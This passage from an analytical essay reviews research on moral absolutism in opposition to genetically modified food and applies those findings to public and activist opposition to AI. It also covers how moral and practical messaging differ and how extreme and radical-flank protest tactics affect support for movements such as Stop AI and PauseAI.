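Scott and colleagues also ran a pilot experiment on 355 people recruited online. Some rated ten arguments for GM food, including the claim that it could prevent blindness among the world's poor, before answering the questions, and the others answered first. Absolutists made up 29 per cent of those who had already seen the arguments and 35 per cent of the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample was so small that the true effect could also be a drop of about 16 points. The pilot is therefore only weak evidence that arguments have no effect.

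### Do the absolutists mean it?

Gray and Schein (2016) argued in *No Absolutism Here* that the question itself was flawed. They gave the example of asking whether child prostitution should be illegal no matter how great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, but because it harms children, and it is almost impossible to imagine child prostitution without that harm. An opponent of GM food who believes it causes cancer may also struggle to imagine it without harm.

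Gray and Schein reanalysed the original data. Among absolutist opponents of GM food, a belief that it was risky explained over 30 times as much of the variation in support for restrictions as disgust did. In *Reply to Gray & Schein*, Inbar and colleagues (2016) responded by comparing absolutists with other opponents, and found that disgust had 2.7 times the weight of perceived risk.

These results are compatible because they concern different questions. Disgust may help explain which people call their opposition absolute, but the more danger those same people see, the stricter the rules they want.

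*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five further studies, in which most supposed absolutists either misunderstood the question or could not validly answer it. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out those who could not answer validly, absolutism fell to nearly zero. After the researchers helped them imagine a world where GM food was safe and useful, most opponents said they would welcome it.

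This seriously weakens the 71 per cent figure. But the screening may have removed some of the most stubborn opponents, since a person who refuses to imagine safe GM food could count as unable to answer.

*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) later found even higher figures in nationally representative samples totalling 1,599 people. The share of opponents who said the consequences would not change their view was 93 per cent in France, 87 per cent in Germany and 81 per cent in the United States. These opponents were also more willing than others to take part in activism.

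Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, asked 636 Germans about donating to a campaign group. Opponents of GM plants were more willing to donate to keep them out than supporters were to donate to let them in. An organiser who needs volunteers may care more about this commitment than about whether opponents would still object given perfect evidence of safety.

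### The protests against modified crops

Some leading activists held a position that no experiment could change. In 1998 Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace in Britain, told a House of Lords committee that his group's opposition to releasing modified organisms was "permanent and definite and complete". He would probably have counted as an absolutist in Scott's survey. But he gave as his reason that major uncertainties would always remain. That is a risk objection with a standard of proof nobody could meet, much like the Stop AI supporter's demand for proof that a system would stay safe forever. Refusing to change one's mind is therefore weak evidence of a hidden categorical objection.

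In July 1999 Melchett and 27 other volunteers cut down a trial crop of GM maize in Norfolk. They told the court they were preventing its pollen from contaminating neighbouring crops, and in 2000 a jury acquitted them of criminal damage. English law can excuse people who damage property to protect other property, but not those who act simply because they think modified maize is unnatural. Activists therefore had a good reason to talk about pollen, whatever else they believed.

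Golden rice is stronger evidence of a hidden moral objection. Scientists engineered it to supply beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, so that fewer poor children would go blind, but opponents still resisted it. Scott and colleagues write that people oppose genetically modified foods even when non-profit groups develop them, so dislike of big companies cannot fully explain the opposition. In 2016, 110 Nobel laureates signed a letter asking Greenpeace to end its campaign against the rice, according to Jauernig and colleagues.

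Greenpeace, however, disputed both the benefit and the safety of golden rice, and argued that more varied diets would do more for malnourished children. If its members believed this, they did not think they were rejecting a cure. In April 2024 a Philippine appeals court withdrew the rice's permits because its safety remained uncertain, which again gave campaigners a reason to argue from risk.

Opponents of GM crops have had much success in Europe. Jauernig and colleagues report that farmers there grow almost no GM crops and that the German law of 1990 makes it nearly impossible to develop them. The chemical company BASF moved its GM unit to the United States in 2012. In 2018 the European Court of Justice decided that equally strict rules should cover newer gene-editing techniques. These rules depend more on how a breeder made a plant than on what the plant does. This suits people who object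 to the technique itself, although the rules' official purpose is to protect health and the environment.

Americans heard many of the same arguments, but food companies put modified maize and soya into a large share of American packaged food. Opposition was wider in Europe, where the mad cow disease scandal of 1996 had given people a reason to distrust official assurances about food. Supermarkets could also replace a modified ingredient fairly cheaply. These differences explain the European victory at least as well as the framing does.

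Even in Europe, policy depends on more than what opponents say they would accept. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Union's governments and parliament agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the rules.

### Moral opposition to AI

Psychologists have found a similar pattern in attitudes to AI. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint about four uses of AI, most participants did not oppose its use, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it even if it proved beneficial. The criticism of the GM surveys applies here too, because these opponents had to imagine benefits that many of them probably do not expect.

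The team also tested behaviour with a grading task, in which people with stronger moral objections to AI were less likely to use it, even when it would have benefited them. A rise of one standard deviation in the moral score, roughly the distance from an average person to the top sixth, was associated with a 42 per cent fall in use. This shows that the answers were related to behaviour, but declining a chatbot's help is very different from protesting against the company that makes it.

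Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, stresses that people who moralise AI are a minority "despite how loud they are". He writes this in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), an essay that asks whether a categorical objection to AI is reasonable.

In *Performance or Principle*, the business researchers Friis and Riley (2025) separated moral from practical resistance to automation by asking Americans to imagine better AI. They collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations. According to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, respondents accepted automating about 30 per cent of the occupations with today's AI, and 58 per cent if AI were cheaper and better than a person. Objections to automating more than a quarter of the occupations therefore disappeared under that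 condition. Friis and Riley found a moral objection to automating about 12 per cent of the occupations, including therapists and clergy.

When *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) asked participants what would change their decision about a use of AI, they also most often mentioned how well it functioned (53.3 per cent). A person who opposes an AI doctor because it misdiagnoses patients should change their mind once it stops doing so.

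People mix risk and morality when they judge a technology. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), 587 Americans rated 100 uses of AI. Perceived risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability explained over 90 per cent of the differences between the uses. So an AI protester who worries about both accidents and dishonesty in AI is fairly typical.

Even a carefully written moral question can draw agreement from people who object because of risk. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons with three statements. One is that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. A pacifist would agree, but so might an engineer who thinks current models make too many mistakes. The other two are that the weapons are unethical and that they are morally unacceptable.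 These fit the pacifist's view better, but the engineer might agree with them too.

All these surveys are about people's views on using AI, which may differ from their views on companies training more powerful models. Someone may oppose replacing therapists with machines but have no objection to such training, or use a chatbot every day but want all of it to stop.

### Moral and practical messages compared

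Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of argument in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*. In three experiments, a total of 4,756 American adults read a moral message against a new technology (crime surveillance or hiring algorithms), a non-moral message against it, or a control message.

Both messages persuaded people. The moral message also made them see the technology more as a question of right and wrong and made them less willing to compromise. The non-moral message made them see it less in moral terms.

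If laboratory protests work the same way, a campaign can win support with either argument, but the supporters will differ. People who joined for moral reasons may hold out longer than those who joined for practical reasons, who are easier to satisfy with a concession. This would help explain why the councillors in Cambridge could agree on rules. But a practical argument about hiring software is very different from a warning that everyone may die, and neither message is much like a photograph of an injured monkey.

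Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) studied the reverse problem of how to answer people who already object. In their conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, they reported that 9 to 31 per cent of absolutists changed their minds, depending on the reply, and that the reply they labelled a "moral counter" did best. They concluded that the opposition responds specifically to moral replies. The slides give no sample sizes, and even the best reply left more than two-thirds of the absolutists unmoved.

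AI campaigners disagree about whether to lead with extinction, and some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this fear in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, using news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits.

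The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout. The large sample makes this good evidence that warnings of catastrophe do not distract from immediate harms, at least among people reading headlines. A campaign is different because it has a limited number of speeches and staff, so time spent on extinction leaves less for biased software.

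The result also has mixed implications for organisers. Warnings about extinction do not seem to reduce people's concern about present harms, but present harms are what most people already care about. However, Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and people can become more worried about AI without becoming more willing to pause it.

Employees are largely missing from these experiments, though *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) includes AI researchers as well as the public. Participants imagined that they worked at a technology company and had come to believe its most advanced model had experiences of its own. Some read that the project had safeguards, some read that it had none, and a control group read neither.

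What people read explained about 12 per cent of the variation in their support for the project, while whether they were AI researchers or members of the public explained only about 1 per cent. So details of safeguards can matter to researchers as well as to the public, even when the worry is a moral one about the model itself. But the experiment cannot show who would resign, because people judging an imaginary project don't have to consider their salary, shares or colleagues.

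### Blocked roads and moderate allies

Protesters' behaviour can affect opinion whatever argument they make. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on protests by several movements, including those for animal rights, against abortion and against Donald Trump. The experiments had 3,399 participants, according to Psyciencia, and three were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plans beforehand.

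In six experiments, people supported a movement less when its members used more extreme tactics, such as blocking a motorway or vandalising property. In five of the six, they also became less favourable to its cause, largely regardless of their own politics. One reason was that they identified less with the protesters, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

These results are unfavorable for groups that block the doors of AI companies. They are not evidence against moral arguments, because the experiments varied protesters' actions rather than their arguments. In real life the actions and arguments are hard to separate, since people who think a laboratory is doing something monstrous may be more willing to break the law to stop it.

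A group's extreme tactics may nevertheless help its more moderate allies. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. People supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical group in the same movement, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison.

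The radical group's tactics produced this effect, not its demands. If the finding applies to AI, Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look moderate, but its call for a permanent ban does little. The experiments kept the moderate group's characteristics the same, so readers could easily tell it apart from the radicals. AI groups can't count on being so easy to tell apart. After the attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's home, PauseAI had to explain why the suspect had been posting on its chat server.

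Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme tactics hurt the movement that used them, but the later experiments found that they helped other groups in the movement. The movement as a whole could gain or lose, depending on how many people can tell its groups apart. Disruption also attracts attention, and Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a possible trade-off between raising awareness and winning support. Experiments miss much of this trade-off because every participant hears about the protest, whether or not it would have made the news.

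Short online experiments also cannot show what happens when a protest continues for years. Readers may forget a single blocked road within a week, but grow to hate people who block it every month. Some protesters would not stop even if they were clearly hurting their cause. People who kneel at Livermore's gate on Good Friday, for example, are unlikely to base that decision on polls. Feinberg and his colleagues acknowledge, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020), that activists may act to express outrage without calculating the effect.
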